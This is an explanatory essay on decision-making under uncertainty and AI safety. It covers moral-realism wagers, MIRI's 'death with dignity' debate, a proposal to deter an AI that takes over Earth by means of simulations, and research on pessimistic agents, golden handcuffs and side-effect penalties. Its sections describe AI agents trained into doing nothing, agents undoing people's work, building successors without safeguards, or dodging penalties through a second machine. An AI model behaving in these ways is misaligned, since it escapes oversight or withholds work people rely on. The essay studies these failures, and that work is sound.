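The third view doesn't help someone who is sure that it is false, and Carlsmith has a version of the deal where it no longer gives a reason to refuse. Martha now pays $100 if nihilism is false and burns everyone if it is true. Carlsmith imagines a court where a judge asks a representative from each kind of world whether you *should* take the deal. The representatives of realism and of the third view say yes. The nihilist can't say that you shouldn't, since her world has no facts about what anyone should do. So the deal seems better on some views and worse on none. Carlsmith refers to the philosopher Jacob Ross for more on this sort of reasoning, and to MacAskill for some problems with it.

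The reasoning is less secure if nihilism gives outcomes *no* value rather than a value of zero. With a value of zero, nihilist worlds add nothing to an option's expected value, even if their probability is 99%. But if the value in those worlds is undefined, any probability of nihilism above zero makes the expected value of every option undefined too. Like the doctor in the infinite universe, the wagerer then has to set those worlds aside before she can compare her options.

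Carlsmith's main objection is to the judge's question. Nihilism implies that there is no reason to care about the children and no reason to be indifferent to them. If the judge had asked what each representative *wanted*, the nihilist would have begged the court to refuse. She can make decisions without any facts about what she should do. For example, if she wants a deer caught in barbed wire to go free, she can untangle it.

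He compares her to a tribe that has stopped believing in a god called Galumph but still loves the temples its ancestors built for him. Two other tribes still believe. A sorcerer offers to add a few bricks to one temple in each believing tribe's land and to burn all thousand of the unbelievers' temples. If the tribes consider only what protects Galumph, they will accept, because nobody claims the fire would hurt him.

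So the dispute is about whether nihilist worlds are unaffectable, which depends on what the agent cares about and not on nihilism alone. Someone who cares about the children only insofar as moral facts make them matter has no influence in a nihilist world, but someone who cares about the children themselves has as much influence there as anywhere else. Even a little concern for the children themselves is enough to change the decision. If the wagerer cares about the children in nihilist worlds only a hundred-thousandth as much as she would if realism were true, their deaths still count for about 0.001 lives on average, which is five times what the money is worth.

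People might stop caring if they really believed in nihilism. The philosopher Richard Hare described a Swiss student who read Camus and concluded in despair that nothing mattered. Hare asked him whose concern the word "matters" expressed, and the student admitted that he was concerned about many things. *If Nothing Matters* accepts that having no reason to care is not a reason to be indifferent, but argues that life would be very unlikely to go on as before. It argues that a person who truly believed nothing was good or bad would have to give up the belief that pain is bad, and every similar belief.

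Even if that is right, it doesn't show that the wager is safe. While she is still uncertain, the person offered the deal can care about what happens to the children in every world she considers possible. A father who knew that an illness might make him stop loving his daughter wouldn't agree to a bet that harmed her only if he fell ill.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay, who used to identify as a wagerer, gives a different reason for acting as if realism is true. Without realism, the commenter says, there seems to be no way to work out what matters. This reason doesn't depend on comparing what could be gained or lost in worlds where realism is true and worlds where it is false. Carlsmith would reply that people can still act on what they want, though he grants that the wager is better than despair for those who really would become indifferent to everything.

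He is less sure about worlds where moral facts exist but require indifference. His examples include versions of total utilitarianism on which no finite act can improve an infinite world. He would still hesitate to let Martha burn people there, but he finds the hesitation harder to defend. He would accept this deal before either of the others.

### Staking everything on moral facts

One fictional dialogue describes an agent, Bob, who doesn't care about the other worlds. Bob has built a superintelligent AI and asks it to do whatever is objectively good. The AI replies that it can't find any meaning in "objectively good", and offers to help Bob work out what he and other thoughtful people value. Bob refuses, because he doesn't want morality to depend on anyone's opinions. The AI estimates a 0.2% chance that it is wrong in a way that would matter to a well-informed Bob. Bob is delighted and tells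 it to work for that possibility.

The 0.2% is spread over a huge number of vague hypotheses, so the AI would have to use up most of the universe's resources just to investigate them. When the AI asks Bob whether he cares about the other 99.8%, he says he doesn't. The dialogue calls this attitude "metaethical fanaticism", and its author hopes readers will decide against it.

Like the radio operator, Bob gives up nothing that he values in the likely worlds, but other people in his universe may lose a great deal because they could have used those resources for something else.

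It is also unclear whether the 0.2% measures anything. Reducing Suffering's *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails* compares the wager to praying to an "Omnibenevolent Square Circle" in case this does enormous good. If realism is as confused as a square circle, there may be no possible world for Bob to act for. But people can be wrong about which ideas are confused, which is why Bob's AI doesn't answer 0%.

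The wager can affect people's decisions even if they never meet an angel or build a superintelligence. Carlsmith thinks the more credible forms of realism predict that intelligent aliens and AI systems would come to agree about ethics, as they would about mathematics. A wagerer would act as if they will agree, even if she thinks they probably won't. If she builds a powerful AI on that basis and is wrong, she could do great harm.

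The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky once accepted a version of the wager, in 1997 according to Reducing Suffering. According to Carlsmith, it led Yudkowsky to want to bring about, as fast as possible, the *singularity*, the arrival of AI far more intelligent than people. He later came to see this as extremely misguided.

### Playing to one's outs

By 2022, Yudkowsky thought AI would probably destroy humanity, and he published a post announcing a "Death With Dignity" strategy for the research institute MIRI. Ladish's *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarises the strategy as three claims. The first is that humanity is very likely doomed, because making AI safe is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. The second is that we should aim to maximise the "log odds" of survival. The third is that we should do this by thinking of the work as dying with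 dignity.

The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and each doubling of the odds adds the same amount to their logarithm. Raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% therefore adds about as much to the log odds as raising it from 50% to 67%. Using log odds doesn't change which plan is best, as long as the agent first works out each plan's overall chance of survival, because a higher chance always means higher log odds.

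A plan can raise the overall chance of survival while lowering the average log odds of its possible results. Suppose a risky plan is equally likely to raise the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.4% or to lower it to 0.01%. It roughly doubles the overall chance, to 0.205%, but lowers the average log odds, because a tenfold fall outweighs a fourfold rise on a log scale.

Counting small gains this way may help people keep working. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* observes that people who care about survival but see no decent chance of it often do nothing. They might stay in bed or spend their salaries on short-term pleasures instead of doing whatever has the best chance. Ladish finds talk of dying with dignity depressing and thinks it would make him less effective. He would rather "play to [his] outs".

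In card games, an out is a card that would still let a losing player win. Suppose a poker player's only outs on the last card are hearts, and 9 of the 46 cards she can't see are hearts, so her chance of winning is about 20%. If she is in the final hand of a tournament and folding would eliminate her, she should play as if the heart were coming, because losing more chips makes no difference. In an ordinary game, she keeps the chips she doesn't bet, so her losses matter. If she stands to win $100 and has to risk $20, she gains about $3.50 on average by playing on. If she has to risk $50, she loses about $21 on average.

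Yudkowsky's objection to planning only for winnable cases is that people rarely stop at one hopeful assumption. They assume several convenient improbabilities at once and then act badly in the real world. Suppose a research group sees no hope unless it has ten more years, so it assumes that it has. The problem still looks too hard, so the group also assumes that every AI company will cooperate, and then that one particular technique will work. If each assumption has a 10% chance and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

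0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

The group is now planning for one world in a thousand, although no single assumption seemed less likely than one in ten. Three more such assumptions would bring the chance down to one in a million. The chance is higher if the assumptions tend to be true together. For example, if the first has a 10% chance, and the second and third each have a 50% chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all three hold is 2.5%.

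A small chance doesn't by itself make the plan wrong. Suppose the plan would raise the chance of survival by 50 percentage points if all three assumptions held. On average it adds 0.05 points. If nothing could help in any other world, the group should go ahead. But another project that would add one percentage point whether or not the assumptions held would be 20 times as good. The hopeful plan might also do damage, perhaps because the group publishes research that helps careless companies. If it lowers the chance of survival by just 0.1 points in the other worlds, it does more harm than good on average.

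| Plan | All three assumptions hold (0.1%) | At least one fails (99.9%) | Average change in the chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful plan, harmless elsewhere | +50 points | 0 | +0.05 points |
| Hopeful plan, slightly harmful elsewhere | +50 points | −0.1 points | About −0.05 points |
| Modest project | +1 point | +1 point | +1 point |

Pursuing a plan that will probably fail is different from planning for a world that probably doesn't exist. One commenter wants more research that is unlikely to succeed but would help a lot in the world as it most likely is. A researcher on such a project can keep her real beliefs about deadlines, companies and everything else, and only the success of her own work is unlikely. The group with three assumptions has to plan as if its surroundings differed from the most likely world in three convenient ways.

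Another commenter suggests that different attitudes suit different people. Those who refuse to accept defeat may lose sight of reality, while those who accept that they will probably lose may stop trying.

### What if the outcome is already settled?

Someone might think working on AI safety is pointless because the outcome, good or bad, is already settled. This idea came up in a dispute between David Matolcsi and Nate Soares of MIRI. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposes, as a kind of insurance, that if humanity builds a safe superintelligence, it should simulate many societies like ours and reward any AI that takes over a simulated Earth but spares the people. An AI that took over the real Earth couldn't tell whether it was in a simulation, so it might give up one planet for the chance of receiving ten.

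The proposal depends on humanity succeeding in enough worlds. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history keeps splitting into branches. Soares points out that a 20% chance of success doesn't mean humanity succeeds in 20% of the branches that start from today. He guesses that the result is "grossly overdetermined", so that nearly all of these branches end the same way and we just don't know which way. If success required 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds, it would happen in about one branch in 4 × 10²². There would then be too few successful branches to trade for even one star in the branches where humanity failed.

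Matolcsi replied that if this were true, Soares should stop working on AI safety and buy bed nets to protect people from malaria. Quantum events can affect whether a researcher falls ill, and even whether a particular person is born. If changes like these hardly ever alter the outcome, then a year of one person's work is very unlikely to alter it either. By his estimate, Soares's position implied that a year of his own work reduced the risk of catastrophe by at most 2⁻⁶², or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

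Another commenter ran the argument in the opposite direction, assuming that Soares's whole career lasts 20 years and reduces the risk by one in 10 billion. A week of his work would then reduce it by about one in 10 trillion. A few chance events could cost him a week or give him an extra one, so 75 such events should be able to change the odds by far more than Soares had suggested.

Soares answered by asking whether someone in a deterministic universe, who didn't know if it would survive, should give up merely because the answer was fixed. They shouldn't, because a determined outcome can still depend on what people do. If a bridge stands because an engineer checked the bolts, her check made a difference, even if the laws of physics made it certain that she would check them. Her world would be unaffectable only if the same thing would have happened to the bridge whatever she did.

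This answer doesn't refute Matolcsi's point, which depends on how sensitive the outcome is and not on determinism. If even large numbers of chance events couldn't change the result, one more year of research probably couldn't either. But Soares is also unsure which kind of world he is in. He agrees that some plausible worlds are much easier to save, and says his choices get their meaning from the worlds that are sensitive to them. He also accepts that small changes matter far more if they happen decades earlier, because different people would then be born.

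Soares could instead say that his choices are correlated with those of similar people in worlds that are still undecided. Matolcsi anticipates this reply and thinks Soares can't consistently use it. Soares had denied that our willingness to pay for the insurance would deserve much credit for a rescue by a more fortunate civilisation. He compared us to a child who watches a firefighter save someone and says he would have done the same if he were big and strong.

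Whether the undecided worlds justify the work depends on what else the person could do. Suppose she could either spend a year on AI safety or earn $40,000 to donate, which would save eight lives at $5,000 each. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the research is better if it reduces the risk of everyone dying by more than one in a billion on average. If she is 99% sure the outcome is already settled, the research has to reduce the risk by more than one in 10 million in the remaining 1% of worlds.

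She can't leave the settled worlds out of this comparison, because her donation might still save people there. If AI is certain to kill everyone within a few years, bed nets give people only those few years. If humanity is certain to be safe, the nets give them the rest of their lives. Her choice makes no difference in the settled worlds only if she is choosing between two ways of working on AI safety and neither has any other effects she cares about.

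If a year of research reduced the risk by at most 2⁻⁶² on average, it would save at most about 2 × 10⁻⁹ expected lives among people alive today. Matolcsi accepts that the work could still be worthwhile if an enormous number of future lives depended on it. If the figure were 2⁻¹⁰⁰, he thinks it would be better to work on malaria.

### How much can the ignored worlds matter?

Suppose an agent is comparing two plans and sets aside worlds with a total probability of d. Let G be how much better the first plan is, on average, in the worlds it still considers, and let L be how much worse that plan is, on average, in the worlds it sets aside. The first plan is better overall if

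(1 − d) × G > d × L

If L is zero, the agent can safely ignore those worlds, however probable they are. If L is above zero, the advice becomes riskier as the agent ignores more worlds. Suppose the first plan saves 1,000 more lives in the worlds the agent considers. An agent that ignores half of all worlds chooses correctly as long as the plan causes fewer than 1,000 extra deaths, on average, in the other half. An agent that ignores 99.9% of them chooses correctly only if the plan causes no more than about one extra death there, on average. The research group with three hopeful assumptions faces this stricter limit.

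The agent's choice must also leave d unchanged. A group that assumes it has ten years might publish results that speed up AI development, making it less likely to have that long. It would then need to compare the plans across all the worlds, using a separate set of probabilities for each plan.

L measures losses by the agent's own values. For Bob, L is zero, so he loses nothing by ignoring 99.8% of the possibilities, even if everyone else loses the resources that his AI uses up.

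## Do rules that avoid harm in other worlds make the agent inactive again?

An agent that plans only for some of its possible worlds may do harm in the rest. A designer could guard against this with a rule that requires checking for worlds where a policy goes wrong. But nearly every act goes wrong in some possible world, so a strict rule might forbid everything except doing nothing.

### Worst cases and regrets

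*Maximin* judges a policy by the world where it does worst, and picks the policy whose worst result is best. *Minimax regret* compares the policy with the best one for each world. The regret of a policy π in a world w is

regret(π, w) = max U(π′, w) − U(π, w), taken over all available policies π′

and the rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose the health officer considers only World A, where there is no epidemic and the drug kills one person, and World B, where the drug saves 1,000 people. She counts lives saved or lost compared with doing nothing.

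| Policy | World A | World B | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Add the drug | −1 | +1,000 | −1 | 1 |

She would do nothing under maximin and add the drug under minimax regret. Neither rule uses probabilities, whereas a threshold ignores only small ones. So under minimax regret she would add the drug however unlikely an epidemic was, like the officer who acted as if an epidemic were certain.

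If she measures everything from inaction, as here, maximin rules out any act that does harm in some world, because doing nothing always scores 0. If she counts total deaths instead, doing nothing leads to 1,000 deaths at worst and adding the drug leads to only one, so maximin favors adding the drug. But if a separate flu kills 2,000 people in World A whatever she does, World A becomes the worst world for both policies, and maximin favors doing nothing again because adding the drug would cause a 2,001st death there. The flu doesn't change her regrets, because it adds the same number of deaths to both policies.

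Maximin can also give an agent no reason to act when there are worlds the agent can't affect. Suppose an asteroid might destroy the town and kill everyone, whatever the officer does. Every policy then has the same worst result, so maximin ranks them all equally. Under either expected utility theory or minimax regret, she can ignore the asteroid.

Minimax regret can also make the agent inactive. If the officer includes World C, where the drug forms a poison and kills 20,000 people, the drug's largest regret rises to 20,000 and she does nothing, even if World C has a probability of one in a trillion. If she could run the perfect test first, her largest regret would be only the 0.1 deaths from the delay, so she would test. Neither minimax regret nor maximin protects people the agent doesn't care about. If the officer cares only about the town and all the deaths are downstream, the two policies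 tie under maximin, and under minimax regret she adds the drug.

Both rules fail if the agent considers every computable environment. For any first action, there is an environment where that action leads to Leike and Hutter's "hell" and every other action leads to "heaven". Every policy that doesn't randomise therefore has the worst possible result and the largest possible regret in some environment, so both rules rank all these policies equally. The rules can give guidance only if the agent considers fewer environments.

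### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that makes such a list. It ranks its models of the world by their probability given what it has observed, then lists them from the most probable down until their probabilities add up to more than β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. It then follows the policy whose lowest expected reward across the listed models is highest. They mention an earlier experiment by Gaskett, who found that extreme pessimism, in which the agent plans for the worst possible return, did more harm than good.

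Suppose the agent has four models and can take either a familiar action or a new one.

| | Model P (0.60) | Model Q (0.30) | Model R (0.08) | Model S (0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar action | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| New action | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |

An agent that maximised expected reward would take the new action, which is worth 0.826 on average. So would a pessimistic agent with β at 0.85, because its list contains only P and Q. With β at 0.95, the list also includes R, where the new action earns 0.2, so the agent takes the familiar action.

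An agent like this rarely explores, so it has a *mentor* who can choose actions for it. The mentor is either a person or a program known to be safe. At each step, the agent picks a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and estimates how well the mentor would do. If the estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case prospects by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses if those prospects are zero.

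Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment and the mentor's real policy are among the agent's models, and that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some positive minimum. They prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance that it asks the mentor falls towards zero. The result holds only in the limit, so it doesn't rule out the agent performing worse than the mentor for a very long time.

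Their safety result concerns events that have never happened before. If a computer can recognise an event cheaply enough, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) / (c × p)

where p is the agent's initial probability for the true environment. To define c, imagine a copy of the true environment in which the event leads to zero reward forever. The agent initially considers this copy c times as probable as the truth.

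Until the event happens, the copy makes the same predictions as the truth, so the agent can't find any evidence against it. If β is high enough, the copy stays on the list. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or lets the mentor decide. The dogmatic prior works in much the same way, using the threat of hell to keep an agent inactive. Here, though, the threat applies only to things that have never happened, and the agent can ask for help.

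The required pessimism can be extreme. If p is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the bound below 1% requires a β of at least 0.9999999. The agent could start by watching the mentor act. If this raised the probability the agent assigns to the true environment to 0.5, a β of 0.999995 would be enough.

A pessimistic officer who valued only the town would still avoid causing the first mass poisoning downstream, because in the copy the poisoning ends her own reward. The agent therefore doesn't need to be told which events are bad or to care about the victims. But for the same reason, she would also avoid unprecedented good events, such as stopping an epidemic with a drug that nobody has ever used.

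How active the agent is therefore depends heavily on the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that as β approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to take an action that the mentor would never take, provided a computer can check this with little enough computation. If the mentor always did nothing, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would do nothing too.

Even so, the agent doesn't become a copy of its mentor. Cohen and Hutter had wondered whether the two would become indistinguishable as β approached 1, but they give a counterexample. The mentor tosses a fair coin at every step. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 0.5, so the mentor averages 0.75. Whatever β is, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, and someone watching its choices is certain to become 99% sure that the coin is biased. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would have only a small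 probability of becoming that sure.

So a pessimistic agent can bring about an overall pattern that its mentor would almost certainly never have produced. This is compatible with the safety result, because the mentor might make the toss that finally convinces the observer. In this example the difference is good, since heads gives a higher reward. But the safety result only guarantees who takes the last step, so it doesn't cover everything the agent did to make that step possible.

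### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a simpler way to make an agent similarly cautious. The agent maximises expected reward, as AIXI does. Its real rewards run from 0 to 1, but it believes that a reward of −L is also possible, for some large L. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose.

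A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected reward per step, with later rewards counting for less, falls to −1 or below. Suppose L is 999 and a new situation seems to carry a 0.2% chance of −999 forever. Even if everything else went perfectly, the expected reward would be

0.998 × 1 + 0.002 × (−999) = −1

and the mentor would take over. The arithmetic is the same as in Pascal's mugging, but here the designers choose the size of the threat and use it to make the agent stop.

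The agent also hands control to a mentor at random for periods of time, to learn from what the mentor does. The chance that such a period starts at step t is t^(−1/3), which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the number of steps at which the agent is noticeably worse than its best mentor grows roughly as T^(2/3) over the first T steps, so the proportion of such steps shrinks to zero. Cohen and Hutter's result included no comparable rate and covered only one mentor.

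The agent never causes an event before a mentor does if L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a constant. Each extra bit in that program doubles the minimum L. A larger L makes the agent slower to copy its mentors. If L is 1,000 times the minimum, the same theorem implies that mentors have to cause the event at least 36 times before the agent can.

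Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it loses some harmless options. It may never reach outcomes that require abilities no mentor has. It also isn't computable, and it might build a successor that lacks the handcuffs and that a mentor couldn't stop. They call for experiments to find out whether any setting makes the agent safe enough without sacrificing too much performance.

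In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study a more restricted class of environments, where the agent can apply what it learns in one state to similar states. They prove that its total loss compared with optimal behaviour and the number of times it asks for help grow more slowly than the length of its life, even though some mistakes are irreversible. Such an agent doesn't have to choose between trying everything and doing nothing, as long as similar situations call for similar actions and someone answers its requests for help.

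### Penalties on side effects

Designers can also charge an agent for changing the world. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) write the reward for reaching a state s as

R(s) = R₀(s) − λ × d(s, b)

where R₀ is the reward the designers specified and b is the *baseline*, the state the world would be in under some default. The *deviation measure*, d, measures how far s is from the baseline, and the *weight*, λ, determines how much each unit of deviation costs.

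The obvious baselines for measuring an agent's impact give it bad incentives. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that an agent which compares the world with its starting state has a reason to undo changes that other people make. Comparing the world with the state it would be in if the agent had never acted can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose the designers reward the agent for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so after collecting its reward, the agent may put the vase back on the belt.

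A third baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. Using this baseline removes the agent's reason to put the vase back, but it can also remove the reason to repair temporary damage. If the agent opens the front door to go shopping and the wind could then knock over a vase, the agent receives the penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it.

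The deviation measure is just as hard to choose. Some measures penalise an agent for making states of the world unreachable, and others for changing how well it could achieve various other goals. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller receives a penalty for each kilogram of waste, so it may prefer a reaction that produces a small amount of poison to one that produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen. Naiff and Goel point out that a slight change in the Earth's balance could shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Under a measure that counts the mass that moves, this shift would be a far larger deviation than killing everyone on Earth.

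### Standing still or doing damage

In a sensitive environment, almost any movement greatly changes what happens later. Suppose a delivery robot can stand still, take a careful route, or take a slightly faster route on which it injures a pedestrian. Taking either route changes the weather months later and who meets whom, which adds 100 to the deviation, and the injury adds 1 more.

| Option | Task reward | Deviation | Total if λ is 0.2 | Total if λ is 0.05 |
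|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful route | 10 | 100 | −10 | 5 |
| Reckless route | 11 | 101 | −9.2 | 5.95 |

With a weight λ of 0.2, the robot stands still, which Lindner and colleagues call an *inaction incentive*. With a weight of 0.05, it moves but takes the reckless route, because the injury counts for less than the time saved. No weight makes it take the careful route, because the reckless route scores higher than the careful one whenever λ is below 1, and the robot stands still once λ is above about 0.11. If the changes to the weather and the chance meetings didn't count, any weight above 1 would make it take the careful route.

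Even when a good weight exists, the designers might miss it. If the injury added 15 to the deviation instead of 1, weights between about 0.067 and 0.1 would work. If a designer started at 1 and kept halving the weight, the robot would still do nothing at 0.125 but would act unsafely at 0.0625. Lindner and colleagues warn that lowering the weight until the agent does its job can lead straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

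An agent that predicts the future better has a stronger reason to do nothing, because it can foresee more of these distant changes. Designers could hide fine details from it, but it might need those details to avoid real harm. Lindner and colleagues prefer Armstrong and Levinstein's suggestion to compare the probabilities of future events with and without the agent's action, averaging over all the other disturbances that could affect them. A storm next year may be just as likely whether or not the robot moves, even though moving changes which storms occur. This method treats unpredictable effects much as Greaves treats the officer's chance meetings. Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version of it when they wrote.

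For the program that wants to save the Library of Alexandria, an inaction incentive could be what the designers want, since even a tiny penalty for cutting off the city's electricity would outweigh its experiment's expected gain. But the penalty has to be proportional to the program's utilities. Multiplying all of them by 10²⁰ without changing the penalty could lead the program to run the experiment after all.

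Some penalties also have a loophole. Naiff and Goel discuss measures that penalise an agent for becoming more able to achieve other goals. The agent could avoid the penalty by building a second machine and letting that become powerful instead, because these measures count only what the agent itself can do.

### Learning to do nothing

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) reports a related effect in real language models. Li and Shi trained agents with a reward for completing a task and a penalty for breaking rules, such as repeating a request that someone has just refused. When they removed the reward and kept only the penalty, success fell to zero in every training run. They call this the "inaction trap". Their penalty applies to specific bad actions rather than to every change in the world, so their results don't test the side-effect penalties directly.

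The agent can become inactive even when there is a reward, if every attempt fails. The reward is then the same whatever the agent does, and only the penalties differ between attempts. As far as its experience shows, the agent can't influence its main goal, and the easiest way to avoid penalties is to stop acting.

With both signals in place, the agents kept working. On a benchmark of tasks that require typing commands into a computer, a small model averaged 0.66 violations per attempt, compared with 3.71 for a model trained only on success. It also took about 13 productive actions per attempt, compared with about 4 for the other model. Both models completed only around a tenth of the tasks, so this is little evidence about whether the penalty would hinder a competent agent. The full method also rewards agents for following the rules and starts with examples of good behaviour. Li works for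 Pine AI, a company with an interest in such agents.

Li and Shi advise designers never to penalise steps just for making no progress, since an agent can avoid that penalty by taking no steps. Their rules cover only what the agent does, so an agent that does nothing breaks none of them, even when someone needs help.

### Is doing nothing safe?

Some researchers use a world without the agent to judge the agent's performance rather than to control the agent. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines *baseline value* as the value people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. Performance below this level is harmful but may not be catastrophic, since a robot that knocks over a vase also performs below it.

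To measure how bad the harm is, they add *orthogonal value*, the expected value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. In the computer game Minecraft, for example, it might be the value of a random arrangement of blocks where a player had been building a city. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is *η-catastrophic* if

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

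In a small grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so any performance of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree η = 0.5.

An agent can exceed the baseline by any amount, so using inaction as the baseline doesn't discourage it from doing good. But the definition averages over everything the designer is uncertain about. If the health officer considers only Worlds A and B, with her original probabilities, adding the drug saves about 9 lives on average, so it beats the baseline even though it probably kills someone. A designer who wanted to prevent harm in each possible world would need another rule.

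The baseline also doesn't guarantee a good result. Marklund and colleagues expect it to be much better than orthogonal value in realistic cases, because people have long been improving the world and would continue to. But they mention contrived cases where people start in a bad state and make it worse. In those cases, an agent that left everything alone would preserve a future worse than a random one.

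Never deploying an agent is also different from deploying one that does nothing. If nobody installs a self-driving system, a person drives the car, but if the system stops acting while driving on a highway, the car will probably crash. Lindner and colleagues use this example to show that inaction can be an unsafe baseline. An agent that compares the results of its actions with a crash may treat steering safely around a bend as a large side effect.

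Doing nothing is also a policy, and its results differ between worlds. If the officer does nothing in World B, 1,000 people die whom she could have saved. Someone who thinks that killing is worse than failing to rescue might still prefer inaction when the numbers are closer. The officer can include that judgement about what matters in her utility function, but it doesn't make inaction harmless. The library program can safely stay idle because nobody relies on it, but if a program that runs the town's water supply stayed idle, people would soon have nothing to drink.

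Handing control to a mentor is a better default than stopping, since a mentor who takes over a car can steer it. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that their mentors only need to know a safe action and don't have to recognise every dangerous one. But the agent's earlier actions may leave the mentor with no safe action, for example if the mentor takes the wheel halfway round a bend. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a safe default for a particular task, such as slowing down and pulling over. They add that this takes time and isn't always feasible, and they regard finding safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control as an open problem.
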